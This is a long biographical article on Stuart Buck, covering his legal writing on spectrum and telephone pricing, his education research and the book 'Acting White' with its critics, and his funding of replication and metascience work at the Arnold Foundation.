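# Stuart Buck: from law and education research to the Good Science Project

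## Training in music and law, and the move to education research

Stuart Buck is an American lawyer and education researcher who went on to fund, and later advocate for, research on how science works. As a vice president of the Laura and John Arnold Foundation in Houston (now Arnold Ventures), he funded projects that tested whether published findings hold up. He now runs the Good Science Project, a think tank on US science funding. He is also a senior adviser to the Social Science Research Council, according to the Federation of American Scientists' profile, *Stuart Buck*.

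A few terms are central to his later career. Metascience is research on how scientists do, fund and publish their work, and on how to improve it. Replication means repeating a published study to see whether its result holds; a direct replication follows the original method as closely as possible. Publication bias is the tendency of authors and journals to publish positive results and leave out the rest, including null results, which show no detectable effect. In preregistration, a partial remedy, researchers publicly record their hypotheses and analysis plan before anyone knows the results.

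Buck (Jeremy Stuart Buck in full) earned a bachelor's degree in guitar performance at the University of Georgia in 1995, a master's in 1997 and a law degree at Harvard in 2000. These dates come from the title page of his doctoral dissertation, *An Analysis of the Legal Obstacles to State Pension Reform* (2012). At Harvard he was an editor of the Harvard Law Review, according to his official biography, the Good Science Project's *Stuart Buck*. He had also earned the highest class of amateur radio licence at thirteen, which helps explain his first subject as a legal writer.

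After Harvard he clerked for two federal appeals judges, David A. Nelson of the Sixth Circuit (2000–01) and Stephen F. Williams of the D.C. Circuit (2001–02). He then practised law in Dallas. The author's note to his article *TELRIC vs. Universal Service* (2003) lists him as an associate at Hughes & Luce in December of that year. Neither the note nor his official biography gives the dates he joined or left the firm.

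The next firm date is April 2009, when the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette ran "Go Ahead: Teach to the Test", a commentary by Buck and Gary Ritter. The Office for Education Policy at the University of Arkansas lists it in its *Publications*. Buck was by then moving into education policy, and in 2010 he published *Acting White*, a book on a taunt aimed at black pupils who do well at school. A University of Arkansas notice from May 2011, *Doctoral Student to Testify Before U.S. Commission on Civil Rights*, describes him as a Harvard-trained lawyer working towards a doctorate. He received the doctorate in December 2012, and the Arnold Foundation hired him that same year.

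### Radio spectrum and telephone lines

During his clerkship years, Buck circulated an article called "Replacing Spectrum Auctions with a Spectrum Commons", which the Stanford Technology Law Review had accepted. Contrary to the prevailing view, it proposed a commons, in which many users share the radio frequencies and nobody holds an exclusive right to them. The US government had controlled the frequencies since 1927, and in the 1990s the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) began auctioning exclusive licences to them. By the middle of that decade, according to Werbach (2003), support for private property in spectrum had become a "new orthodoxy", and the FCC wanted licence holders to be able to lease their frequencies to others.

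According to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's summary, *Replacing Spectrum Auctions with a Spectrum Commons*, Buck argued that new technologies such as spread spectrum and ultra-wideband had made it obsolete to divide spectrum into separate allotments. The old case for exclusive licences was that two transmitters on the same frequency in the same place can drown each other out, so somebody has to keep them apart. A spread-spectrum radio, however, scatters its signal over a wide range of frequencies according to a code, and a receiver with the code can reassemble the message and treat other signals as faint background noise. An ultra-wideband radio sends very short pulses across an even wider range at very low power. If many such devices can share the same frequencies, the spectrum has no natural divisions for the government to sell.

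The standard objection is that open access still causes interference. Stuart Minor Benjamin, a law professor at Duke, raised it against commons advocates in general in *Spectrum Abundance and the Choice Between Private and Public Control* (2003). The advocates had already argued that low-power devices that repeat one another's messages could form a network that avoids the problem. Benjamin replied that such a network is not open, because somebody must control which devices may transmit, so the choice is between a private controller and a public one. He granted that a private owner might seek a monopoly, but he thought government was slow and exposed to lobbying. He also pointed out that if the networks failed to develop as planned, taxpayers would bear the loss under a commons, whereas shareholders would bear it under private ownership.

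Benjamin's reply seriously weakens the case for a commons without rules. It weakens the engineering claim less, since clever radios might still make exclusive frequencies wasteful even if someone has to certify the radios. Buck seems to have stayed on good terms with the other side, since Benjamin thanked him, among others, for comments on the article. In September 2003, in his blog post *Spectrum Commons*, Buck also recommended a paper by Kevin Werbach, who called both the property and the commons positions incomplete and proposed regulating devices rather than frequencies.

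Buck published two more law review articles in 2003. One, which he summarised in *Law Review Articles* (2003), dealt with the test courts should use when someone challenges an agency's regulation as contrary to statute. The other, the telephone article, shows much more fully how he reasoned about incentives. Local phone companies had long had to charge all customers roughly the same price, regardless of what each cost to serve. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 then required them to lease their lines to competitors at a price based on cost. Buck called the combination "utterly perverse" and built a small model to show why.

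Suppose a state has 50,000 urban business customers who cost $20 a month each to serve, 50,000 suburban households at $40, and 10,000 rural customers at $100. The total is $4 million a month, or $36.36 a customer if everyone pays the same. Each business overpays by $16.36, which covers a discount of $3.64 for each suburban household and $63.64 for each rural customer. If a competitor signs up all the businesses at slightly under $36.36 and leases their lines from the original company at $20, the original company loses money on each of its remaining 60,000 customers, about $818,000 a month in total.

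Buck called the model highly stylised. It omits the public funds that reimburse companies for serving expensive areas, but he considered those funds too poorly targeted to solve the problem. He also saw little hope of a political remedy, because voters hate higher phone bills and, according to economic studies he cited, regulators favour influential groups. He looked instead to the courts, writing that a federal judge would "hopefully" be insulated from such pressure and could find that the rules took the companies' property without just compensation. He remained suspicious of organised interests, and of rules that reward the wrong behaviour, when he moved into education.

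### Vouchers for disabled pupils

At Arkansas, Buck worked with Jay P. Greene, a professor of education reform and prominent supporter of school choice, who later directed his dissertation. Their first large joint article, *The Case for Special Education Vouchers*, appeared in the Winter 2010 issue of *Education Next*. Under a special education voucher, the state pays for a disabled child to attend a private school the parents choose. Florida, Georgia, Ohio and Utah had such programmes, with more than 22,000 pupils between them.

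Federal law already entitled every disabled child to a free and appropriate education, in a private school if necessary. Greene and Buck argued that parents could seldom enforce this right. If the district opposed a private place, the family had to go through a hearing and perhaps the courts, and districts won 62.5 percent of decisions in one analysis of such disputes. The parents of Joseph Murphy, a New York boy with dyslexia, won, but the litigation took seven years and left them with a $29,350 bill for their expert. Nationally, 1.1 percent of disabled pupils were in private schools at their parents' initiative. In Florida, whose McKay Scholarship programme offered vouchers, 6.7 percent attended private schools at public expense.

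The article also considered how vouchers affect school districts' incentives. Many states paid districts extra for each pupil they classed as disabled, which gave them a reason to class too many. Greene and Buck expected vouchers to reduce this problem, because a district that labelled a child as disabled would also make it possible for the family to leave with a voucher. Critics feared that vouchers would make it worse, since parents might seek a diagnosis to get the money. Greene and Buck cited a Florida study by Greene's research team. It found that the chance of a public school identifying a pupil as having a specific learning disability fell by 15 percent when the average number of voucher-accepting private schools (7.6) opened within five miles. A second study by Greene's team found that test scores of disabled pupils who stayed in public schools rose with such competition, though only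 by about 0.05 of a standard deviation.

Other evidence in the article is weaker. In a survey of McKay families, 30.2 percent said that their old public school had provided all the services federal law required, while 86 percent said that the private school provided all the services it had promised. These are different standards, and the people answering had already chosen to leave the public school. Voucher pupils did not take the state tests, so the article has no test results for the children who used the vouchers. Greene and Buck thought it might be best for these pupils to continue not taking them. They argued that disabled children have such varied goals that a state test is often a poor measure of their progress, and that parents can judge a school and leave it.

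Sara Mead, an education analyst at the New America Foundation, objected in a letter to the journal. She wrote that few disabled children were in private placements because the vast majority could and did get an appropriate education in public schools. She argued that vouchers created "perverse incentives for parents and educators", and that the authors had not shown that disabled children needed extra options more than other pupils in poor schools. She also questioned their motives. A 2010 post on Greene's blog, *Sara Mead’s inscrutable opposition to McKay Scholarships*, quotes her line that using disabled children to win support for vouchers "may be smart politics" but did not make the vouchers good policy.

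The two men answered in *Assertions Can't Trump Research in the Debate over Special Ed Vouchers*. They complained that Mead had offered no evidence of her own, compared her letter to Monty Python's "argument clinic" sketch, and asked that everyone leave motives aside and "stick to the evidence". They had the stronger case on over-identification, because Mead had predicted an effect and they could cite a study that found the opposite, though only for one category of disability in one state. Their evidence on the adequacy of public schools supports less than they claimed. Districts might win most disputes because the process favours them, or because most of the complaints are weak. A sixfold rise in private placement shows that families will take a voucher when the state offers one, which is compatible with Mead's view that most public schools were already meeting their obligations.

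### Merit pay for teachers

In 2010, merit pay, which ties teachers' salaries to classroom results, was popular with education reformers, and the federal government was encouraging states to adopt it. In *Blocked, Diluted, and Co-opted* (2011), Buck and Greene found that no more than 500 of some 14,000 school districts, about 3.5 percent, had merit pay, even counting the most token plans.

Buck and Greene blamed interest groups, above all the teachers' unions. Some plans never started. Cincinnati's teachers voted one down by 1,892 to 73 in 2002, and in 2009 some 88 percent of Florida's districts stayed out of a programme that the state would have paid for. Other plans survived in a form that rewarded nearly everyone or rewarded the wrong things. In Houston, 88 percent of eligible employees received a bonus. In 22 Minnesota districts, only 27 of roughly 4,200 teachers went without a raise.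 Denver's much-praised scheme gave a permanent increase of $3,300 for a graduate degree but a one-time award of at most $2,403.26 when pupils exceeded expectations for growth. Buck and Greene also cited a case from an Arizona auditor's report, in which a district paid a bonus if algebra scores rose by 10 percent between a test before the course and a test after it. Scores rose by almost 90 percent, as would be expected when pupils had not studied algebra before the first test.

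These cases make dilution easy to believe. Blocking is harder to measure, and the authors admitted that they could not list every defeated proposal, since most would-be sponsors presumably never tried. Their examples also don't establish how far union leaders were overriding their members rather than speaking for them, though the Cincinnati vote suggests they were speaking for them.

A separate question is whether merit pay works when it is not weakened. A randomised trial in Nashville, run by a Vanderbilt University team, offered teachers bonuses of up to $15,000 and found virtually no effect on test scores; a gain in fifth-grade mathematics disappeared the following year. Early results from a randomised programme in New York City were also unpromising overall. On the other side, Buck and Greene cited a comparison of 27 countries, in which pupils scored about a quarter of a standard deviation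 higher in mathematics where teachers had some form of performance pay. Unlike the Nashville trial, that comparison cannot rule out other differences between the groups as the explanation. But the trial tested only whether bonuses made existing teachers more effective, and Buck and Greene were right that it could not show whether merit pay would attract better people into teaching over many years.

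They ended with "measured skepticism about the merit of merit pay" unless strong competition between schools came with it. Their doubts predate the Nashville result. In a conference paper from the spring of 2010, which Greene quoted in *Merit Pay Bust*, a blog post of that September, they had described merit pay as an attempt to recreate a market inside a state monopoly, and argued that even officials who got the incentives right could expect their successors to undo the work. The Nashville trial made Greene more sceptical, and he suggested that teachers might already believe they were doing their best. Buck commented below the post that teachers might be trying to do better but not know how, or might be unable to because of their own limits or because their pupils were already working as hard as they were willing to. A bigger bonus would change little for teachers in either position.

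In these years Buck wanted data in place of assertion, and he gave weight to a randomised trial whose results went against a policy he found attractive in theory. He was also writing as an advocate of school choice, and both articles conclude in favour of it. Neither discusses publication bias or preregistration. The voucher article relies heavily on studies by one of its own authors, which it openly discloses.

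### The dissertation on pensions

Buck's doctoral programme taught him linear algebra, econometrics and statistics, as he recalled in an interview for Clearer Thinking's *Statistics Intuitions and Social Science Reproducibility* (2021). His dissertation nevertheless returned to law, and dealt with state pensions. State pension funds were short by about $700 billion under their own optimistic assumptions about investment returns, and by as much as $4.4 trillion under the most cautious assumptions he cited. Attempts by states to cut benefits led to lawsuits in at least fifteen jurisdictions. The plaintiffs mainly argued that a pension is a contract, which the federal and state constitutions forbid a legislature to break. Many policymakers had concluded that they could change the terms only for new hires.

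Buck argued instead that a pension is salary the employer pays late. A state may not take back wages for work already done, but it may offer lower wages from next year. In the same way, he argued, the contract should protect the pension benefits a worker has already earned but let the state change those earned through future work. He applied this to the yearly cost-of-living increase that most retirees receive. If a state promises 3 percent during the first year of a thirty-year career and 2.5 percent during the other twenty-nine, the worker has earned the weighted average, about 2.517 percent.

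The rule would let legislatures trim the future benefits of current staff, but Buck also used it to criticise courts in Colorado and Minnesota for suggesting that states could reduce retirees' increases without regard to the years they had worked under the older terms. He allowed an exception for a true fiscal emergency, which he thought Rhode Island arguably faced. Much of the dissertation deals with reforms in which past and future are hard to separate, such as a higher retirement age.

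The Center for Retirement Research at Boston College made the same distinction in *Legal Constraints on Changes in State and Local Pensions*. It recommended tying the contract to the time when the worker performs the service, which would protect benefits already earned but allow later ones to change. It also found that the law in most states constrains cuts to current workers' future benefits, so Buck was arguing for a change to the law in most states.

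## The 2010 book "Acting White" and its critics

While he was still a doctoral student, Buck published *Acting White: The Ironic Legacy of Desegregation* (Yale University Press, 2010). "Acting white" is a taunt that some black pupils aim at studious black classmates. The anthropologists Signithia Fordham and John Ogbu had written about it in 1986, and Barack Obama had condemned it in his 2004 Democratic convention speech. Buck investigated when and why the taunt began, and he concluded that it grew out of the way officials desegregated schools after *Brown v. Board of Education*, the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against segregated schooling.

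In a three-part interview with Beliefnet, Buck traced his interest in the subject to his reading after he and his wife adopted a black son. He had read that black children in white families were often accused of "acting white." He had also read an article for the fiftieth anniversary of *Brown* in which a former pupil mourned the loss of the all-black schools.

### From closed schools to a taunt

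Buck found no evidence that black schoolchildren used the taunt under slavery or legal segregation, though some white adults did. In a passage reprinted by GOOD, he cites the historian Leon Litwack on nineteenth-century whites who said of a successful black person, "He think he white." The segregated black schools were often short of money, but their teachers, principals and best pupils were all black, so a child there had no reason to associate academic success with whites.

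Under court orders to integrate, white-controlled school boards closed black schools and kept white ones open. According to figures Buck collected, cited in a Washington Times review (2010), North Carolina had only 13 of its 226 black high schools left within eight years of desegregation, and the number of black principals in nine Southern states fell from 1,424 to 225 within a decade. Schools also lost many black teachers. Gainesville, Georgia, had 70 in 1966 and 22 three years later, according to a *Learning Curve* newspaper column based on an interview with Buck (Downey, 2010). The town's black high school, built in 1962, closed after seven years.

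Black pupils now entered schools that whites ran, where many met hostile classmates and teachers who expected little of them. Schools also sorted pupils by ability (called tracking), which often put most black pupils in lower-level classes and most white pupils in higher-level ones. Buck argued that a black pupil who moved to the "smart" class down the hall seemed to other black pupils to be deserting them. He considered their reaction ugly but normal, because groups that feel threatened demand loyalty. He told Beliefnet that "heretics are more of a threat than non-believers," meaning that a group resents a dissenting member more than an outsider.

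Buck denied that this was an argument for returning to segregation. He compared segregation to a cancer, and the losses he described to the side effects of the treatment. He also wrote that desegregation had benefited the nation overall. When Beliefnet asked what would have been wiser, he said officials should have kept more black schools open and assigned white pupils to them. He admitted that in the 1950s and 1960s this would have caused even more upheaval and driven more white families away.

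### Dating the taunt

Buck relied mostly on people's memories to show that the taunt began with desegregation. He said that people who had attended black schools before desegregation testified "unanimously" in autobiographies, newspaper articles and interviews that the idea was foreign to them. He acknowledged that nobody had run national surveys on the subject at the time, and that children could have said such things without anyone recording them.

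That is a serious gap. Adults may forget the cruelties of a school they loved and lost, and people who write autobiographies have often done well. But some of the testimony is more specific. In The Root's *An Antidote to the 'Acting White' Phenomenon*, the linguist John McWhorter, whose own book *Losing the Race* (2000) had made the taunt a central theme, recalled that his mother's classmates in 1940s Atlanta teased her as a "walking encyclopedia" but didn't accuse her of thinking she was white. If her experience was typical, children had long mocked the studious, and the insult became racial later.

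Only some of Buck's stories from the first years of integration are about black pupils being resented for doing well at school. Ron Kirk, later the first black mayor of Dallas, helped integrate a junior high school in Austin, and neighbourhood friends wanted to fight him because he went to school with white children. Leo Hamilton had similar trouble in Baton Rouge. Neither man said he had been attacked for his grades. But the writer Kitty Oliver recalled that black pupils had once applauded clever classmates and began to push them into the "white" category after desegregation. Together these accounts make it likely that the racial taunt became common in the 1960s, though they are weaker evidence that it was absent before then.

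Buck told Beliefnet that readers should be wary of how often social scientists' research happens to confirm what the researchers already believed. This concern became central to his later career.

### Grades and friends

Buck's main statistical support came from the Harvard economist Roland Fryer. *An Empirical Analysis of 'Acting White'* (Fryer and Torelli, 2005) used a national survey of about 90,000 pupils who entered grades 7 to 12 in 1994–95, at 175 schools. Two earlier national studies had found no special social penalty for black high achievers, but they relied on pupils' own estimates of their popularity. Fryer and Torelli suspected that teenagers overstate their popularity. The newer survey asked each pupil to list up to five male and five female friends, so the researchers could see whom others named.

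Fryer and Torelli counted friends of the same race and gave more weight to a mention from a popular pupil. Each pupil's score is proportional to the combined scores of the pupils who name him or her, so the scores must be solved for together. If A is the table of who names whom in a school, the scores x satisfy Ax = λx. Fryer and Torelli took the solution with the largest λ, scaled it so that the scores added up to 1, and multiplied by λ, which measures the popularity of the racial group in that school as a whole. They then standardised the results to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

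White pupils became more popular as their grades rose. Black pupils did too, though more modestly, up to a grade-point average of about 3.5 (4.0 means straight As). Above that, black pupils with higher grades had fewer friends. A black pupil with a 4.0 had on average 1.5 fewer same-race friends than a white pupil with a 4.0, and for Hispanic pupils the difference was 3. In *Acting White*, an article for a general audience, Fryer (2006) added that a black pupil with straight As was about as popular as one with a 2.9. For black boys the decline began earlier, at 3.25. Some accounts of Buck's book overstate this result. Downey's column, for example, describes black children as less popular the better their grades, which is true only near the top of the range.

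Fryer found no penalty for black pupils in private schools, or in schools where more than 80 percent of pupils were black. He divided the other schools by whether they had more or fewer friendships across racial lines than their racial make-up would predict. The penalty was about twice as large in the schools with more of these friendships. Among pupils with grade averages of 3.5 or higher, it was almost five times as large.

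These numbers are less certain than they look. Fryer and Torelli (2010), in the version published by the *Journal of Public Economics*, called the racial differences "potentially important" but warned that "imprecise estimates make definitive conclusions difficult". Ronald Ferguson, another Harvard researcher, accepted in a letter to *Education Next* that black pupils with As had fewer friends in integrated public schools, but said that accusations of acting white might or might not be the reason. Gene Demby, in *The American Prospect* (2010), suggested that black pupils in advanced classes might be teased because they spend most of the day with children who are not black.

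A study that followed more than 13,000 pupils for a year gave Buck some independent support. Greene (2010) passed on Dan Willingham's summary of it in the blog post *Acting White*. White, Latino and Asian pupils with higher grades at the start tended to feel more socially accepted by the end. Black pupils with higher grades tended to feel less accepted, and this relation was stronger. The negative relation appeared only in high-achieving schools with few black pupils. Because the study measured grades first, it is better evidence that grades affect acceptance than a single survey would be, although it relies on self-reports, which Fryer distrusted. Greene thought the findings mostly supported Buck.

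### Whether desegregation was the cause

Even if Fryer's pattern is exactly right, it cannot establish Buck's historical account. The survey compares schools in the mid-1990s, a generation after the closures, so it can show where the penalty existed then but not when it began. Pupils also weren't randomly assigned to integrated or mostly black schools, and the two kinds of school may differ in many other ways. Nor does the comparison distinguish between two parts of Buck's explanation, the loss of black schools and daily contact with white classmates. A better test would compare districts that closed their black schools with districts that integrated and kept them open.

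Other cases suggest that school closures aren't necessary for this hostility to arise. In the late 1990s Ferguson found an anti-intellectual culture among black pupils in Shaker Heights, a prosperous Ohio suburb that had been integrated for generations. Fryer pointed to similar insults among the Maori of New Zealand, the Buraku outcasts of Japan and the British working class. He argued that investing in education signals to classmates that a pupil may soon leave the group, so a low-achieving group in close contact with outsiders punishes its best pupils. This fits Buck's view of group loyalty well, but it makes desegregation only one of several possible triggers.

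Much else was changing in black America during the same years. McWhorter, the book's most enthusiastic reviewer, wrote in The New Republic's *Guilt Trip* that Buck had "conclusively" explained the taunt. Yet he guessed that it became common around 1966 because the Black Power movement went mainstream that year. He thought the movement and desegregation worked together, but the date alone cannot show how much each contributed.

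In his Slate review, *How to Understand "Acting White"*, the legal scholar Richard Thompson Ford (2010) praised the book's "nuance and compassion" and found its story largely compelling, but he thought Buck's focus on schools was too narrow. In Ford's broader explanation, factories and middle-class families left the inner cities after the civil rights movement, and successful black people moved to places that had previously excluded them. He argued that black schools would have declined even if nobody had closed them, because talented people who would once have taught there could now get better-paid jobs elsewhere. Buck had ruled out poverty as the cause, because black families under segregation had been poorer and had still pursued education eagerly. Ford replied that the new problem was isolation, which became much worse in the same period.

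Ford's objection weakens Buck's argument from dates, but it does not easily explain Fryer's comparison of schools. If isolation in poor neighbourhoods were the main cause, the penalty should be worst in mostly black schools, where Fryer found none. McWhorter made much the same reply in The Root.

Jamelle Bouie, also writing in The American Prospect, called the comparison with segregated schools "something of a tautology", since an accusation of acting white has little force where there are no white pupils. That is a fair point about the taunt, but it doesn't explain the difference Fryer found when he measured friendships. In mostly black schools, black pupils did not lose friends over good grades.

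### Tracking inside integrated schools

According to the publisher's description of *Integration Interrupted*, the sociologist Karolyn Tyson, like Buck, traces the link between success and whiteness to the years after *Brown*. She attributes it to tracking, and finds anxiety about acting white only where advanced and gifted classes have very few black pupils. On this account, the taunt arises because schools teach children to connect race with achievement.

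In an earlier study, *It's not "a black thing"* (2005), Tyson, Darity and Domini Castellino drew on interviews at eight North Carolina secondary schools. They found that high achievers of every race risk being called nerds or geeks, and that school structure helped explain when the insult became racial. In some schools it was about class instead, and low-income white pupils were accused of acting "high and mighty". The study also concluded that some black pupils do carry a burden of acting white, but that it is not prevalent among black pupils and cannot be attributed specifically to black culture. The textbook *Exploring Education* reprinted the study in 2017.

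William Darity applied this argument to Fryer in a letter printed beside Ferguson's. He wrote that Fryer lacked data on the racial make-up of advanced classes, and that when a class has only one or two black pupils, black schoolmates outside it may harass them. He also disputed Fordham and Ogbu's 1986 study, which had reported the problem in a mostly black school. He said that none of the pupils it quoted mentioned a fear of being called a race traitor. If he was right, this removes the best-known apparent exception to Buck's theory, along with much of the early evidence for the taunt.

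Buck did not dispute that tracking matters. He told Beliefnet that he expected the taunt in any school where most black pupils sat in the slower classes and most white pupils in the faster ones. The disagreement is over whether the loss of black schools and principals had to come first. Tyson's explanation does not require that loss, and it has the advantage that researchers can check it in schools today. It also points to a different remedy, changing who gets into advanced classes. Buck doubted that quotas would help, because pupils can usually tell when a school has placed them among better-prepared classmates.

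### The proposed remedies and the achievement gap

Buck suggested letting some pupils choose an all-black school, recruiting more black teachers, especially men, and relaxing the certification rules that he thought kept good black teachers out. His most radical idea came from the sociologist James Coleman, who argued that pupils cheer their school's athletes because a win brings credit to everyone, while a classmate who gets top marks makes the rest look worse. Coleman wanted schools to give few or no individual grades and to compete against one another in debates, science fairs and mathematics tournaments.

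An unsigned 2010 review in *Publishers Weekly* called Buck's solutions "implausible—and almost risible" and the book repetitive. McWhorter welcomed the idea of all-black schools but doubted that the country would adopt the contests. Stafford Palmieri reviewed the book favourably for the Fordham Institute, an education think tank, but also thought that abolishing grades might go too far. Coleman's reasoning about incentives is sensible, but he only suspected that motivation would benefit. Buck proposed a large change on much weaker evidence than he had demanded in the argument over vouchers.

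How much any remedy could achieve depends on whether the taunt lowers black pupils' results. McWhorter believed that it explained much of the gap in grades and test scores between black and white pupils. The sociologist Angel Harris tested the wider theory behind that belief, that black pupils disengage from school because they expect discrimination to deny them its rewards. Harris says that his book *Kids Don't Want to Fail* (2011) used six datasets, two of them from England, and more than 150 outcomes. According to the publisher's summary, he concluded that poor preparation in elementary school, rather than a negative attitude, accounts for black pupils' underperformance in secondary school.

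Harris had objected that earlier researchers compared pupils' attitudes without accounting for what the pupils already knew. A teenager who is far behind may come to dislike school, and a survey taken at that age can make this dislike look like the cause of poor achievement rather than the result. His conclusion strongly challenges McWhorter's claim about the achievement gap. It weakens Buck's historical thesis less, because a taunt can begin with desegregation and hurt the children who hear it without explaining much of the difference in average scores. Harris's conclusion may also help explain the tracking that Buck and Tyson describe, because if black children reach secondary school less well prepared, a school that sorts by prior achievement will put more of them in the lower classes.

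## Funding research on research at the Arnold Foundation

Buck became the Arnold Foundation's first director of research in early 2012. John Arnold had made several billion dollars running a hedge fund, and he and his wife Laura planned to give away more than 90 percent of their wealth. They wanted to fund policies backed by good evidence in fields such as education and criminal justice. In a personal history published in the Good Science Project's newsletter in 2023, Buck described how this led him to metascience. He wrote it from memory and old emails and asked several people, including John Arnold, to check it.

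Buck traces the foundation's interest to a conversation with Arnold in mid-2012. They had just spoken by phone to Jim Manzi, who had written a book on evidence-based policy and doubted that a foundation could do much to promote such policy. Arnold then asked whether Buck had seen the news about John Bargh, a Yale psychologist. Bargh had reported in the 1990s that students walked more slowly after reading words associated with old age. Another team had failed to reproduce the effect, and Bargh had reacted angrily. Buck and Arnold began to discuss what the story meant for their plans. A policy could be "evidence-based" and still not work if many published findings were false and others never reached print.

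Two years after asking everyone in the quarrel over school vouchers to stick to the evidence, Buck began reading about how reliable published evidence was. He was struck by a 2005 article in which John Ioannidis, a professor of medicine, argued that most published research findings are false. For example, suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas, 100 of which are true, with studies large enough to detect a real effect half the time. They will find 50 real effects and, at the usual 5 percent threshold, about 45 false positives from the 900 wrong ideas, so nearly half of their positive results will be wrong. The share of wrong results rises if they try several analyses and report the best one. Buck acknowledged that Ioannidis's estimate depended on assumptions like these, but he found the case convincing enough to act on, and the Arnolds asked him to look for remedies.

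Buck says he went on to award more than $60 million. The Philanthropy Roundtable says the foundation had spent more than $80 million on the problem by 2017, so the two totals probably cover different sets of grants. It also quotes Ioannidis comparing the foundation to the Medici. The foundation had given his research centre at Stanford $4.9 million.

### The Center for Open Science

The first large grant went to Brian Nosek, a psychologist at the University of Virginia. In 2007 and 2008, Nosek had asked NIH and NSF to fund several ideas for more open research, and both turned him down, according to Michael Nielsen and Kanjun Qiu, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A Vision of Metascience* (2022). In an interview, BJKS Podcast's *Brian Nosek*, he recalled that some reviewers thought his data-sharing platform would change everything, while others asked why anyone would fund it when scientists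 don't like sharing data.

Nosek kept his work going with fees from corporate lectures. His graduate student Jeff Spies built the Open Science Framework, a website where researchers can store data and register their plans. Nosek also recruited volunteers for the Reproducibility Project: Psychology, in which each team repeated one study from the 2008 issues of three leading journals.

Buck and Nosek remember the start of the grant somewhat differently. Buck says Nosek hoped for a research post at perhaps $50,000 a year. Nosek told the podcast that $500,000 would have been "incredible", and that when the foundation asked for a budget, he sent the most outlandish one he could imagine, $17 million over five years. The foundation's president, Denis Calabrese, asked whether Nosek could leave the university and do this work full time, and that suggestion led to the Center for Open Science.

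The foundation gave $5.25 million, including $250,000 to complete 100 psychology replications. Buck recalls that the rest covered three years of operating costs, but he said four years in the University of Virginia's launch announcement, *New Center for Open Science Designed to Increase Research Transparency*. Small discrepancies like this are a reason not to rely on his history for exact details.

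The annual figures in the Center for Open Science's *Our Sponsors* add up to about $26 million from the Arnold Foundation between 2013 and 2019. Other funders gradually joined. In 2019 the centre listed $3.1 million from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and $2.6 million from the Arnolds.

*Science* published the psychology results in 2015. Of the 97 original studies that had reported a statistically significant effect, 36 percent had a significant effect again when replicated, and the average effect was about half its original size. The replication teams judged 39 percent of the attempts successful. Buck calls the $250,000 grant easily the highest-impact one he ever made.

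Accounts differ on how much of this would have happened without him. Nosek wrote to Buck in April 2015 that the project would otherwise have produced "maybe a few dozen completed replications and contestable results". A participant in the online discussion *Funding the reproducibility crises as effective giving* said the volunteers were already "firmly on track" for the *Science* paper before the Arnolds appeared. Researchers were working in their spare time and paying the people they studied out of their own pockets.

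Nosek's version has better support, because he wrote it at the time and gave details. In the summer of 2014, more than two years into the project, the team expected to finish barely more than 30 replications, until two paid coordinators pushed everyone towards 100. But the participant remembered a plan for about 50 studies, and a smaller paper might well have appeared without the grant. Nosek also says that four funders contacted him after the first press coverage, so another funder might have paid for the project.

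### The fight over the psychology result

The attacks began before the results were out. In 2014 Nosek and a colleague, Daniel Lakens, edited a special issue of the journal *Social Psychology* made up of replications. One team repeated a study by Simone Schnall, who had found that people judged some wrongs less harshly after thinking about cleanliness. The team used much larger samples and found no such effect. Schnall said her critics were bullying her. Daniel Gilbert, a prominent Harvard psychologist, took her side. He wrote of "replication police" and "second stringers", and compared Schnall to Rosa Parks.

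Buck concluded that the foundation had upset people who deserved it. He likened Gilbert to a rich man who protests about tax audits before anyone has audited him, and who "might well have something to hide". The comparison was unfair, since a scientist can object to a replication because it is bad. But Buck had a good point that the Arnolds were well placed to fund such work, because they had no need to stay on good terms with psychologists, whereas an NSF programme officer on leave from a psychology department might hesitate to anger the field's leading figures.

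Gilbert made a more serious case in *Science* in 2016, with Gary King, Stephen Pettigrew and Timothy Wilson. They argued that some replications had departed too far from the originals. In one case, the original researchers asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, while the replicators asked Americans to imagine the consequences of a honeymoon. They added that a single attempt will often miss a real effect by chance. They found that replications succeeded 59.7 percent of the time when the original researchers had endorsed the method beforehand, and 15.4 percent of the time otherwise. They concluded that the data were consistent with psychology being highly reproducible.

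Nosek and many of his co-authors replied in the same issue that the difference in endorsement was only a correlation, since authors who doubted their own findings might have been less willing to endorse a test of them. They argued that the data justified neither an optimistic nor a pessimistic conclusion about the field.

*Many Labs 5* (2020) tested part of Gilbert's argument. Charles Ebersole and colleagues took ten of the replications whose methods had worried the original authors, revised the methods with help from expert reviewers, and ran both versions in several laboratories. If poor methods had caused the failures, the revised versions should have done better, but the median correlation was 0.05 with the revised methods and 0.04 with the old ones, compared with 0.37 in the original studies. Gilbert was right that one failed replication is weak evidence about a finding, but his main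 explanation for the low success rate did not hold up in the cases where it was most likely to apply.

Newer projects have also found high failure rates. In 2025 the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, which repeated biomedical experiments from Brazilian laboratories, reported success rates between 15 and 45 percent, depending on the criterion. Results from the DARPA programme that paid the Center for Open Science appeared in *Nature* in 2026 and covered 164 papers from across the social and behavioural sciences. About half of the papers replicated, and effects were typically less than half their original size.

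### The cancer biology project

In 2011 and 2012 the drug companies Bayer and Amgen reported that they could seldom reproduce promising academic findings. Amgen succeeded with 6 of 53. Neither company released much detail, so outsiders could not check the claims. Buck funded an open test, the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology. He describes it as a partnership between Elizabeth Iorns, who had launched the Reproducibility Initiative, and the Center for Open Science, where Tim Errington led the work. Iorns's co-founder gave a different account in a reply to Buck's history in the Good Science Project newsletter, writing that he and Iorns had run the project and managed the replications, while the centre handled the money.

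The plan was to repeat key experiments from 50 prominent papers. The journal *eLife* would review the protocol before each experiment, and reviewers of the finished study would ignore whether it had reproduced the original result. This format, called a registered report, is meant to prevent publication bias.

Money was the first difficulty. The Arnold grant was $1.3 million, according to the Center for Open Science's *Reproducibility Project*. Grens's *Reproducibility Initiative Shrinks* reports that the organisers had expected each study to cost $25,000 to $35,000, but the figure rose to about $40,000, and they cut the list to 37 papers. They later cut it to 18, according to Kwon's *Effort to Reproduce Cancer Studies Scales Down to 18 Papers*. The final count of 23 includes five papers for which the team completed only some of the registered experiments.

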